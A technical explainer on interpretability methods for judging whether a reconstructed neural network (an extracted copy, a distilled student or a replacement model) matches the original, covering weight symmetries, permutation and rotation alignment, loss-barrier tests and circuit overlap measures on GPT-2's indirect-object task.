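# Comparing weights and circuits to check whether a reconstructed neural network matches the original

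## Original networks, reconstructions and kinds of match

A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts using examples. People rebuild existing networks for various reasons. A rival or an attacker may want a copy of a model that its owner offers only as a paid service, an engineer may want a small model that answers like a big one, and a researcher may want a version whose inner workings are easier to read. The existing network is the original, and the rebuilt one is the surrogate.

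It is easy to test whether the surrogate gives the same answers as the original on a chosen set of inputs, but much harder to establish whether it reaches them in the same way. The difference matters whenever anyone uses the surrogate to explain the original or to predict its behaviour on new inputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms put a list in the same order by different steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, want surrogates that follow the same steps as the original.

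### What a network is made of

Olah's note also contains a network small enough to write on one line. It computes the absolute value of a number x:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

It has two neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, here the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. One neuron multiplies x by 1 and the other by −1. For x = −3 they produce 0 and 3, which add up to 3. These two outputs are called activations, and they depend on the input. The multipliers 1 and −1 are the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. In a network of realistic size, a layer has thousands of neurons, and their weights form a weight matrix, a table with one row per neuron and one column per input.

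Modern language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the stream as a shared channel that each component reads from and adds its output to. The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier components, so a researcher can ask how much any one of them contributed.

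The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's. Two matrix products determine what a head does. The QK product (W_QᵀW_K) scores how strongly one position should read from another, and the OV product (W_O W_V) determines what the head copies across. MLP layers work on each position separately. Like the absolute-value network, they apply a matrix, a nonlinear function and then another matrix, but they are much wider. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", attention heads might bring information about the landmark to the last word while MLP layers supply the fact that it stands in Rome, though real networks divide the work less neatly.

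### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe an unusually small one, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, in a model they trained on Python code. Its task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the type of mark to the end.

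Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution. The simplest way is to set its output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual level of activity. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) therefore replaced outputs with an average over related sentences. This removed information that varied between the sentences, such as which name appeared, and kept what was constant, such as the grammar.

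Patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a method in which a researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting one chosen activation with its saved value, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so a shift points to the part of the network that deals with which landmark it is.

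Patching from a correct run into a corrupted one shows whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the other direction shows whether it is necessary. The two results differ when components are redundant. If either of two heads can produce the right answer alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, but restoring either one brings it back.

### The indirect-object task

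Much of the research on circuits uses one task, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, because John is doing the giving. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and studied how they are completed by GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model is old and weak by present standards but convenient to analyze.

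The usual score is the logit difference. A language model gives every possible next token a number, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Heimersheim and Nanda favour this score because it ignores components that only make names in general more likely, and because contributions from different components roughly add up in it. However, a patch that damages the network can raise the score by lowering the logit of a confident wrong answer, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

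Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and the name movers copy the name that remains. Backup name movers take over the copying only when an experimenter knocks out the regular ones.

Other networks can do the task just as well with different equipment. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when patched in from another sentence, carry the answer with them. GPT-2 small needs three heads. Five models of the same architecture, trained by one recipe from different random seeds, need two each, and all six models score between 98.9% and 99.8%. Under a stricter threshold even the five disagree among themselves, some needing two heads and some three. (Three is so far below 26 because Wang and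 colleagues set out to include every head with a part in the task, whereas He and colleagues wanted the fewest that suffice.)

### Four kinds of surrogate

The most literal way to reconstruct a network is to recover its parameters from its outputs. A ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces that meet in a crease wherever a neuron switches on or off. Someone who can choose the inputs can locate these creases and work out the weights from the changes in slope. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) traces extraction attacks from 2016 onwards. Early attacks copied a network's behaviour but did not recover its parameters correctly. Later ones recover the parameters even when the network returns only its top answer, by examining how the boundary between two answers bends. Cryptographers still work on the method, as *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) shows.

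Distillation trains a new network, the student, on the outputs of the original, the teacher, without aiming to recover the original's weights. The student can have a different size and depth, and ordinary distillation does not constrain its internals. For instance, DistilGPT-2 has half the layers of GPT-2 small, and *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that it lost the indirect-object circuit altogether.

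A replacement model keeps part of the original and swaps the rest for something more readable. The usual substitute is a transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe as a wider layer that stands in for an MLP layer and has only a few units active at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer version, whose units can write to every later layer as well as their own. Their largest version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, after excluding easy ones. For any single prompt, adding correction terms and freezing the attention patterns made the outputs match exactly. They warn that even this exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism.

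Olah shows how a reconstruction can get the mechanism wrong. When a single input made up about 5% of the training data, a transcoder for the absolute-value network developed a unit that recognised this input and produced the whole answer by itself. The original network processes that input the same way as any other. Training had rewarded the transcoder for using few active units, and memorising a common input is an easy way to do that.

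The last kind of surrogate is a separate network with its own weights, linked to the original during training. Gao and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero (all but about one in a thousand in their sparsest models) and coupled it to an ordinary dense model through "bridges". A bridge before each attention and MLP layer translates activations between the two models in both directions. During training, they also ran hybrids, in which computation starts in one network and crosses a bridge into the other, and penalised any departure from the dense model's output. This constrains the surrogate at many intermediate points, whereas distillation constrains only its final output. Gao and colleagues call their results with bridges preliminary.

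### Levels of match

Two networks can agree at six levels.

| Level | What the two networks share |
|---|---|
| Outputs on test data | Answers to a finite list of inputs |
| Function | Answers to every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried (functional equivalence) |
| Activations | Internal values, layer by layer, on the same inputs |
| Weights | The parameters themselves |
| Circuits | The components that do a given task, and the connections between them |
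| Responses to intervention | The effect of ablating or patching corresponding parts |

Identical weights in identical architectures settle everything else in the table. Very little follows in the other direction.

Two networks can agree on test data and still compute different functions. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, trained an image classifier with a backdoor that makes it label any picture with a small black diamond in the corner as the digit 9. Comparing outputs only on pictures without the diamond does not reveal the backdoor.

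Two networks can also compute the same function by different mechanisms. A network with one neuron and a direct connection from input to output can compute 2·ReLU(x) − x, which is again the absolute value of x. If its neuron is set to zero, an input of 3 gives −3, whereas ablating neurons in the two-neuron network never gives a negative number. He and colleagues constructed a larger pair, a network with feedback loops and a one-way chain, whose output statistics are identical at a chosen delay. No number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish them, but recording one interior unit does so with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

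If two networks' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the gap, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. But similar outputs can come from dissimilar activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds this even in networks with no nonlinear functions, where solutions that compute the same mapping differ in their sensitivity to noise. Networks with similar activations can also be wired differently. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) argues that the standard similarity scores measure what a population of neurons does collectively, but not how the neurons divide the work.

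A match between circuits covers only the task that defined them, and two circuits can list the same heads even though the heads compute different things. A match under intervention covers only the interventions tried, but it is still a more demanding test than comparing outputs. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven language models on yes/no reading questions, first by their confidence in each answer and then by how that confidence changed when one sentence was deleted from the prompt. The median squared correlation between two models was 0.718 for confidence and 0.451 for the response to deletion. Much of that gap comes from both models tending to answer correctly. Among questions whose answer is "true", the figures are 0.498 and 0.428, and among those whose answer is "false", the gap vanishes. The models were also trained independently, not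 reconstructed, and deleting a sentence changes the input rather than a component of the network. The experiment is better evidence for testing outputs and responses to intervention separately than for any fixed ranking of the two.

### Two errors and four views

A check on a surrogate can miss a difference between mechanisms, as comparing outputs does with the two absolute-value networks. It can also report a difference when the same mechanism is written in another order or basis. Changes of this second kind are symmetries of the network. For example, swapping the neurons in the two-neuron network, doubling their input weights and halving their output weights leaves the function and, by any reasonable standard, the mechanism unchanged. But the input weights go from (1, −1) to (−2, 2), and the cosine similarity between them is −1, the score for exact opposites.

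A more forgiving measure is less likely to miss a real match but more likely to report a false one. Most measures of activation similarity ignore the order of neurons, and many also ignore rotations. Klabunde and colleagues note that rotations matter when the axes have meaning, for example when one axis of a word representation runs from "bright" to "dark". They also report the objection that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change treats all full-rank activations as equivalent once a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs.

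Researchers therefore disagree about what counts as a match, and most positions fall under four views. On the weights view, two networks match when their parameters are the same, apart from differences that cannot affect the function. On the circuits view, they match when corresponding components do the same jobs and are connected in the same way. On the interventions view, they match when the same change to corresponding parts has the same effect in both, which is how Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness. On the algorithm view, they match when one description of the steps, at a stated level of detail, is true of both networks, whichever parts carry out the steps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) turns this last idea into a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent.

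## Comparing weights after removing their symmetries

The argument for comparing weights is that if a surrogate's weights equal the original's, there is nothing left to check. The comparison also needs no test data, so it cannot miss a hidden behaviour, such as the image classifier's backdoor, just because nobody tried the input that triggers it.

In practice the weights are hardly ever equal, even when the surrogate is a perfect copy, because many settings of the weights give the same function by the same steps. An analyst therefore has to undo the harmless differences before comparing. (Whether networks with the same function must then have the same weights is a question for identifiability theorems, and the answer depends on the architecture.)

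### A two-neuron example

Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(2x₂)

Its first layer has one row of weights per neuron, (1, 0) and (0, 2), and both output weights are 1. Now take a copy:

g(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₂) + 0.25·ReLU(4x₁)

The copy's rows are (0, 1) and (4, 0), with output weights 2 and 0.25. The two networks compute the same function. For example, both output 13 for the inputs 3 and 5. But their first layers, written as single lists, are (1, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 4, 0). Each list has zeros where the other has nonzero numbers, so their cosine similarity is 0, the score for perpendicular vectors.

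Swapping the copy's neurons turns its list into (4, 0, 0, 1) and raises the cosine to 6/√85, or about 0.65. The weights still differ in scale. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, dividing a neuron's input weights by a positive factor and multiplying its output weight by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. Dividing (4, 0) by 4 and multiplying its output weight by 4 gives input weights (1, 0) and output weight 1. Doubling (0, 1) and halving its output weight gives input weights (0, 2) and output weight 1. The copy's weights now match the original's, and the cosine is 1.

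The factors 4 and 2 came from looking at the original. An analyst can instead put both networks into a standard form by scaling every neuron's input vector to length 1 and multiplying its output weight by the vector's original length. The original then has a neuron (1, 0) with output weight 1 and a neuron (0, 1) with output weight 2, and the copy has the same pair in the opposite order. The allowed rescalings depend on the nonlinearity. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists any positive factor for ReLU but only a change of sign for tanh, an S-shaped nonlinearity.

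The comparison has to include the output weights. The network 3·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) has the same first layer as the original, so the cosine between their first layers is 1, but the two networks compute different functions.

### Which changes are harmless

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) sort the weight changes that leave a transformer's output unchanged into four classes, each occurring in a different part of the transformer.

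| Class | Permitted change | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reordering units | Neurons in an MLP layer |
| Semi-permutation | Reordering units, or splitting one into parts that add up to it | Attention heads within a layer; MLP neurons if they use ReLU |
| Orthogonal | Rotating or reflecting the coordinates | The residual stream |
| Invertible | Any linear change that another can undo | Inside a head, between query and key and between value and output |

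Permutations alone give a network an enormous number of equivalent versions. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate that the number of ways to reorder the units of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has more than 55,000 digits.

Splitting works for ReLU neurons because ReLU(z) = ReLU(0.3z) + ReLU(0.7z). It works for attention heads because a layer adds up its heads' outputs. Two heads with the same attention pattern, one copying at 30% strength and the other at 70%, together produce the same output as one head at full strength. GPT-2's MLP neurons use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and can only be reordered.

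The residual stream can be rotated without changing the network's output if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it absorbs the rotation. This works because the normalisation step before each component rescales the vector according to its length, which rotation preserves. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the vector's mean and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, so an analyst must first fold these two operations into the neighbouring matrices.

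The four classes do not include the rescaling in the two-neuron example. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) think symmetries other than reordering are unlikely to matter much between networks produced by ordinary training. That may be right for such networks, but rescaling can matter for a surrogate extracted from outputs, because a ReLU network's outputs do not determine how a neuron's strength divides between its input and output weights. The attacker has to pick a scale, with no reason to expect it to match the original's.

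### Attention heads and their products

An attention head computes a query W_Q x from the position that is reading and a key W_K y from a position it might read. Its score is the dot product of the two:

(W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K) y

An attention head's query and key matrices affect its scores only through their product, so multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix A and W_K by the transposed inverse of A leaves the scores unchanged. In the simplest case, flipping the sign of every query and key weight gives each matrix a cosine similarity of −1 with its original, but the head behaves exactly as before. The value and output matrices have the same symmetry, because multiplying W_V by an invertible matrix can be canceled by multiplying W_O by its inverse.

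Comparing the four matrices one by one is therefore close to meaningless. Theus and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with 6 layers of 8 heads, each head working in 64 dimensions. A has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free numbers, and each head has two such matrices to choose, which makes nearly 400,000 independent ways to alter the weights of one model without altering anything it does. The QK and OV products stay the same under all of them, so Theus and colleagues treat the products as the standard form of a head. There is a theorem behind this choice. As Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate it, reordering the heads and inserting matrices that cancel are the only symmetries of a standard attention layer, barring special cases such as two heads with the same QK product. (A split head is one of these special cases.)

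The theorem does not carry over to most recent language models, which use rotary position encoding. These models turn queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score between two tokens at distance d becomes

xᵀ(W_Qᵀ T_d W_K) y

where T_d is a rotation. Now A cancels only if it commutes with the rotations, and the 4,096 free numbers shrink to 64. Two rotary heads can have the same plain QK product and still attend differently. Suppose one two-dimensional head has W_Q and W_K both equal to the identity, and another has W_Q = diag(2, ½) and W_K = diag(½, 2). Both products are the identity. But at a distance where T_d is a quarter turn, the score between x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1) is −1 in the first head and −4 in the second. For rotary models an analyst needs to compare W_Qᵀ T_d W_K at several distances. The OV product needs no such care, because the rotation does not touch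 it.

### Alignment, step by step

Let A be the original network and B a surrogate with the same architecture. Alignment searches for the reorderings and the rotation that bring B's weights as close to A's as possible. ⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of matrices X and Y, and ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X.

**Neurons.** For every neuron i in A and every neuron j in B, compute a similarity score, the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. Then choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. This is a linear assignment problem, and standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm solve it exactly without trying every pairing. In the two-neuron example, after the step to standard form, keeping the copy's order gives a total of 4 and swapping gives 7, so the algorithm swaps.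 For an MLP layer with input matrix W₁ and output matrix W₂, the best reordering P maximises

⟨W₁ᴬ, P W₁ᴮ Rᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, R W₂ᴮ Pᵀ⟩

where R is the rotation that carries B's residual stream into A's coordinates.

The approach comes from *Git Re-Basin*, which handled only permutations. In the networks that Ainsworth and colleagues studied, each layer feeds directly into the next, so reordering one layer changes the scores in its neighbours. They prove that finding the best reordering of all layers together is NP-hard, which makes an exact solution impractical for networks of any substantial size. They therefore hold all layers but one fixed, find the best reordering of that layer, move to another, and repeat until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes but can stop at a pairing that is not the best. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends the method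 to models in which a gating mechanism combines several subnetworks.

**Heads.** Pairing heads is also an assignment problem, this time with a cost to minimise:

cost(i, j) = ‖QKᵢᴬ − R·QKⱼᴮ·Rᵀ‖² + ‖OVᵢᴬ − R·OVⱼᴮ·Rᵀ‖²

An algorithm has to pair the heads before it matches any units inside them. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* that if an algorithm treats all the heads in a layer as one big matrix and reorders its rows, rows from different heads end up in the same head and the function changes. They pair heads by the singular values of the query, key and value matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its input along its main directions. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the singular values, so the pairing does not depend on R. But doubling W_Q and halving W_K changes the singular values of both matrices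 without changing what the head computes. Two heads can also have the same singular values but stretch their inputs in entirely different directions. For these reasons, the cost based on products is the better choice for checking a copy.

One-to-one matching of attention heads can't fully account for a surrogate that has split one of the original's heads into two. At best, one of the two parts is matched to the original head, and its OV product is the wrong size.

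**The residual stream.** Collect vectors from A's residual stream as the columns of a matrix Xᴬ, and the corresponding vectors from B as the columns of Xᴮ. Suitable vectors are the token embeddings and the directions that paired neurons read from and write to. The task is to find the rotation or reflection R that minimises

‖Xᴬ − R Xᴮ‖², subject to RᵀR = I

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. Singular value decomposition factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. If Xᴬ(Xᴮ)ᵀ decomposes as UΣVᵀ, dropping the stretch Σ gives the solution, R = UVᵀ.

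The three steps depend on each other, since pairing neurons requires R and computing R requires paired neurons. If both networks use the same vocabulary, their token embeddings already correspond and can supply a first estimate of R. One then repeats the steps. For small vision transformers (transformers that classify images), Theus and colleagues found that the alignment stopped improving after about five rounds. When they allowed the residual stream to be reordered but not rotated, further rounds did not significantly improve the alignment.

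Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, shuffled the neurons of several networks, including two image classifiers with their published weights, and tried to restore the original order. The weight matching of *Git Re-Basin* put every neuron back, leaving a distance of zero from the original weights. OT4P, a method that searches through continuous rotations, restored over 99% of the neurons in both classifiers but never all of them, and at one setting it restored only 15% in a network that encodes a three-dimensional scene. A failed match can therefore be the fault of the algorithm, even in the easiest case, where the copy is exact apart from the shuffling.

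Theus and colleagues also tried soft permutations, which blend several neurons into one. These can improve a merged model, but they slightly change the function the network computes, so they are not symmetries. An analyst who uses them to check a surrogate is comparing the original with an altered version of the surrogate.

Alignment also requires the two networks to have corresponding weights. If they differ in width, a rectangular version of R can embed the narrower residual stream in the wider one without changing the function. A difference in depth is harder to handle because these methods pair layer with layer, and DistilGPT-2, for example, has half as many layers as its teacher. Comparing weights is therefore most useful for extracted copies, where the attacker tries to recover the original's own parameters, and is of little use for most distilled students.

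### Measuring what is left

After alignment, the most direct measure is the relative Frobenius error, ‖Wᴬ − Wᴮ‖ / ‖Wᴬ‖. It is 0 for identical matrices, 1 if the surrogate's weights are all zero, and about 1.41 for two unrelated matrices of equal norm.

Cosine similarity, ⟨Wᴬ, Wᴮ⟩ / (‖Wᴬ‖·‖Wᴮ‖), ignores overall scale, so a surrogate whose weights are all 10% too large still scores 1. Even when the matrices have equal norm, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a relative error of 14%.

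Subspace angles are useful for comparing attention heads. In the small GPT-2 models, each head reads from a subspace of at most 64 dimensions in the 512-dimensional residual stream. If the columns of E and F are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspaces two heads read from, the singular values of EᵀF are the cosines of the angles between those subspaces. When every angle is zero, the heads read from the same subspace, though they may still process what they read differently.

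All of these are averages, and an average over a large matrix can hide an important difference. Suppose a surrogate matches a layer of 2,048 neurons perfectly, except that one neuron has unrelated input weights of the same size. The relative error is only about 3% and the cosine is 0.9995, but that one neuron may be enough for a backdoor. Weight comparison is appealing largely because it can catch what test data miss, so it makes sense to report the worst-matching neuron and head along with the average.

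Some surrogates come as a collection of parts, with no matrix to set beside the original's. Parameter decomposition, for example, splits a network's weights into a sum of components, each of which is supposed to be one mechanism. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use two measures for this case. For each column of the original matrix W, mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) takes the component whose corresponding column points in the most similar direction, and averages these best cosines:

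MMCS = average over j of max over c of cos(column j of component c, column j of W)

The mean L2 ratio is the length of a component's column divided by the length of W's corresponding column, averaged over the same best-matching components. It is needed because a component can point in the right direction but be far too small.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method on toy models whose mechanisms they knew in advance. The smallest model compresses five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each input feature uses only its own column of W, so the five columns are the five mechanisms. They started with 20 components, of which five came to match the columns and the rest shrank to almost nothing. In all four such models, the largest with 40 features in 10 dimensions, MMCS was 1.000 and the L2 ratio was between 0.992 and 1.031. The earlier method, attribution-based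 parameter decomposition, found the directions in two of these models, with MMCS of 0.998 and 0.996. But its components were too short, with L2 ratios of 0.893 and 0.935.

These scores are less conclusive than they look. A decomposition with a single component equal to W would score 1 on both measures without separating anything. This cannot happen with the stochastic method, because its components are rank-one matrices. The columns of such a matrix all lie along one line, so no component can match two columns that point in different directions. The attribution-based method has no such restriction. MMCS also takes the best match among many candidates, so chance raises it when there are few dimensions. Both methods train their components to add up to the original's weights, so the scores show whether the methods divided those weights correctly, not whether the weights could be recovered without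 access to them.

Two people with identical copies of a network can disagree about how to divide its weights into mechanisms, even when they agree on the total. In another toy model, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the attribution-based method split the output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function. The stochastic method found a single mechanism that spans the entire matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues blame a badly chosen setting in the older, attribution-based method, and they may well be right, but the weights alone did not show which division was correct.

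### The interpolation test

Another way to compare two aligned networks is to mix them. Take a weighted average of their parameters,

θ(λ) = λθᴬ + (1 − λ)θᴮ

and move λ from 0 to 1. At each point, measure the loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions on test data. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds the matching average of the two networks' own losses:

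barrier = max over λ of [ L(θ(λ)) − λL(θᴬ) − (1 − λ)L(θᴮ) ]

If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. Without alignment, averaging the weights of two good networks usually produces a bad one, because it blends neurons with unrelated functions.

Theus and colleagues measured barriers between networks that differed only in their random seed. They used a pair of small GPT-2 models, and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs.

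| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For a language model, a barrier of 4.35 means that the worst mixture gives the correct next token about 77 times less probability, on a geometric average, than the two models do. A barrier of 0.41 means it gives 1.5 times less.

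The bottom two rows need careful interpretation because learned matching is trained on nearly the same quantity as the reported score. It starts from weight matching, then trains the alignment to lower the loss of mixtures near the midpoint, so a low barrier is partly a result of the training objective. However, this training hardly changed the pairings of neurons and heads, and most of the gain came from modest corrections to the rotation. When training did not start from weight matching, a barrier remained even after 15 passes through the data.

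Two networks can have no barrier between them and still work differently, without being the same network up to symmetry. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the available data, as when each kind of animal is always photographed against its own background. Network A computes ReLU(x₁) and network B computes ReLU(x₂). Every mixture of their weights computes ReLU(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂), which on these data equals the output of both A and B, so the barrier is exactly zero. But the two networks rely on different inputs, and because each has only one neuron, reordering can't reduce their relative Frobenius error of 1.41.

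Lubana and colleagues created a similar situation with real images by adding to CIFAR-10 photographs a small box whose position revealed the correct label. A network trained with the boxes relied on them and did much worse when they were moved at random, while a network trained without them was unaffected. The test did detect the difference in this case, since no straight path of low loss joined the two networks, even after permutation, although a curved one did. They argue from such results and a supporting analysis that a barrier which survives alignment implies different mechanisms, meaning that the networks ignore different changes to the input. They do not claim the converse, that different mechanisms imply such a barrier, which a check on a surrogate would need.

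A barrier is also weak evidence that two networks have different mechanisms. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that failing to find a good permutation doesn't show that none exists, because there are so many possible permutations. They also found that barriers between image classifiers shrank as they made the networks wider, in one case to zero. Perhaps narrow networks do differ more in mechanism, but it seems at least as likely that wide ones tolerate averaging better because they have more spare capacity. Tran and colleagues find that connectivity between transformers depends heavily on the type of position encoding, which has more to do with architecture than with whether one network reproduces another.

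Networks trained on quite different data can also merge well, so a good merge does not show that one network is a reconstruction of the other. Ainsworth and colleagues split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into halves and trained two networks, each on data drawn 80% from a different half. After weight matching, a mixture of the two networks' weights had a lower test loss than either network alone, though not a higher accuracy.

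Shared training can also lower the barrier. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths typically appear either after alignment or when two models share the early part of their training. A student that starts from its teacher's weights may therefore show a low barrier even if distillation changed its circuits.

The distance between the aligned weights is the better evidence of whether a surrogate is a copy. When Horioka and colleagues shuffled a network that encodes a three-dimensional scene, weight matching brought the distance back to exactly zero. When they instead trained two such networks on the same scene from different starting points, images from the halfway mixture of the two scored 6.2 decibels for quality without alignment, 11.1 after weight matching and 14.4 with their own method, which still left some blur.

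## Comparing circuits part by part

A student with half its teacher's layers can still do a task in the same way as its teacher, even though the two can't be compared weight by weight. If the student's attention heads complete indirect-object sentences by the same steps, in the same order, as those of GPT-2 small, most people would call this the same mechanism, whichever layers the heads are in. This is the main argument for comparing circuits, which also suits researchers who want to explain one behaviour rather than a whole network. A student can fail the comparison, as DistilGPT-2 does.

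### From a task to a circuit

The analyst starts with a task and a contrast input. For the indirect-object task, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely as the next word. Components that only handle what the two sentences share then score zero, so the analyst leaves them out of the circuit.

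The next step is to score the connections. Through the residual stream, each component has a connection to every later one, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in all. Patching each connection separately would take one run per connection. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from slopes:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of component u on the normal and the corrupted sentence, and ∇ᵥL is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of component v. The slope at one point can be misleading, because the loss may be flat there even though changing zᵤ all the way to z′ᵤ would alter the answer. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over several inputs between the corrupted and the normal one. Most of the studies below use this version, called EAP-IG.

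The analyst then keeps the connections with the largest scores, positive or negative, until the circuit reproduces enough of the behaviour. The usual measure is normalised faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

A circuit's faithfulness is F = (m_C − m₀)/(m − m₀), where m is the full network's score on normal inputs, m₀ is its score on corrupted inputs, and m_C is its score on normal inputs when every connection outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. A common target for F is 0.85. F can exceed 1 if the circuit omits connections that push the network away from the right answer.

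### Pairing parts across networks

Two circuits in the same network can be compared without first matching their parts, because head 9 in layer 9 is the same head in both. In separately trained networks, a head's number doesn't identify its counterpart. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applies the same search procedure to GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2. It finds five heads in DistilGPT-2 that matter for a copying task, but rightly does not treat them as counterparts of the heads it finds in GPT-2 small. The procedure shows which heads matter, and heads can matter for different reasons.

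One way to pair heads is by role. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate test for each type of head, such as measuring how strongly a head copies the name it attends to. A head counts as a given type only if it scores above 10% on that type's test and ablating it lowers the logit difference.

However, a head's role describes it only coarsely. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that one name mover in GPT-2 small copies the right name whichever of the two names appears first, but receives very different signals in the two cases. Two other heads, in different layers, receive closely matching signals. Pairing heads by role could therefore produce different matches than pairing them by signal.

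### A worked example

Suppose that, after pairing, both networks have a head D that detects the repeated name, a head S that suppresses it, and two heads, M and B, that copy the remaining name. The table gives the importance of each connection, scaled so that each column sums to 1.

| Connection | Original | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| D → S | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| S → M | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| M → output | 0.40 | 0.20 |
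| S → B | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| B → output | 0.03 | 0.25 |

If the analyst keeps every connection that scores above 0.05, the original's circuit A has three connections and the surrogate's circuit B* has all five. The commonest measure of overlap is intersection over union, also called Jaccard similarity:

IoU = |A ∩ B*| / |A ∪ B*|

The overlap is 3/5, or 0.6, for connections and 3/4, or 0.75, for heads. Connection overlap is usually stricter, because two circuits can contain the same heads with different connections between them.

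Recall is the share of one circuit that the other contains. The surrogate's circuit contains all of the original's, so its recall is 1. The original's circuit contains only 60% of the surrogate's, so its recall is 0.6.

Neither measure uses the sizes of the scores. Weighted graph edit distance does, by adding up the differences between the two columns. Here it is 0.80, on a scale from 0 for identical scores to 2 for circuits with nothing in common. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores:

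ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a connection's two ranks and n is the number of connections. The squared differences add up to 22, which gives ρ = −0.10, or roughly no relation.

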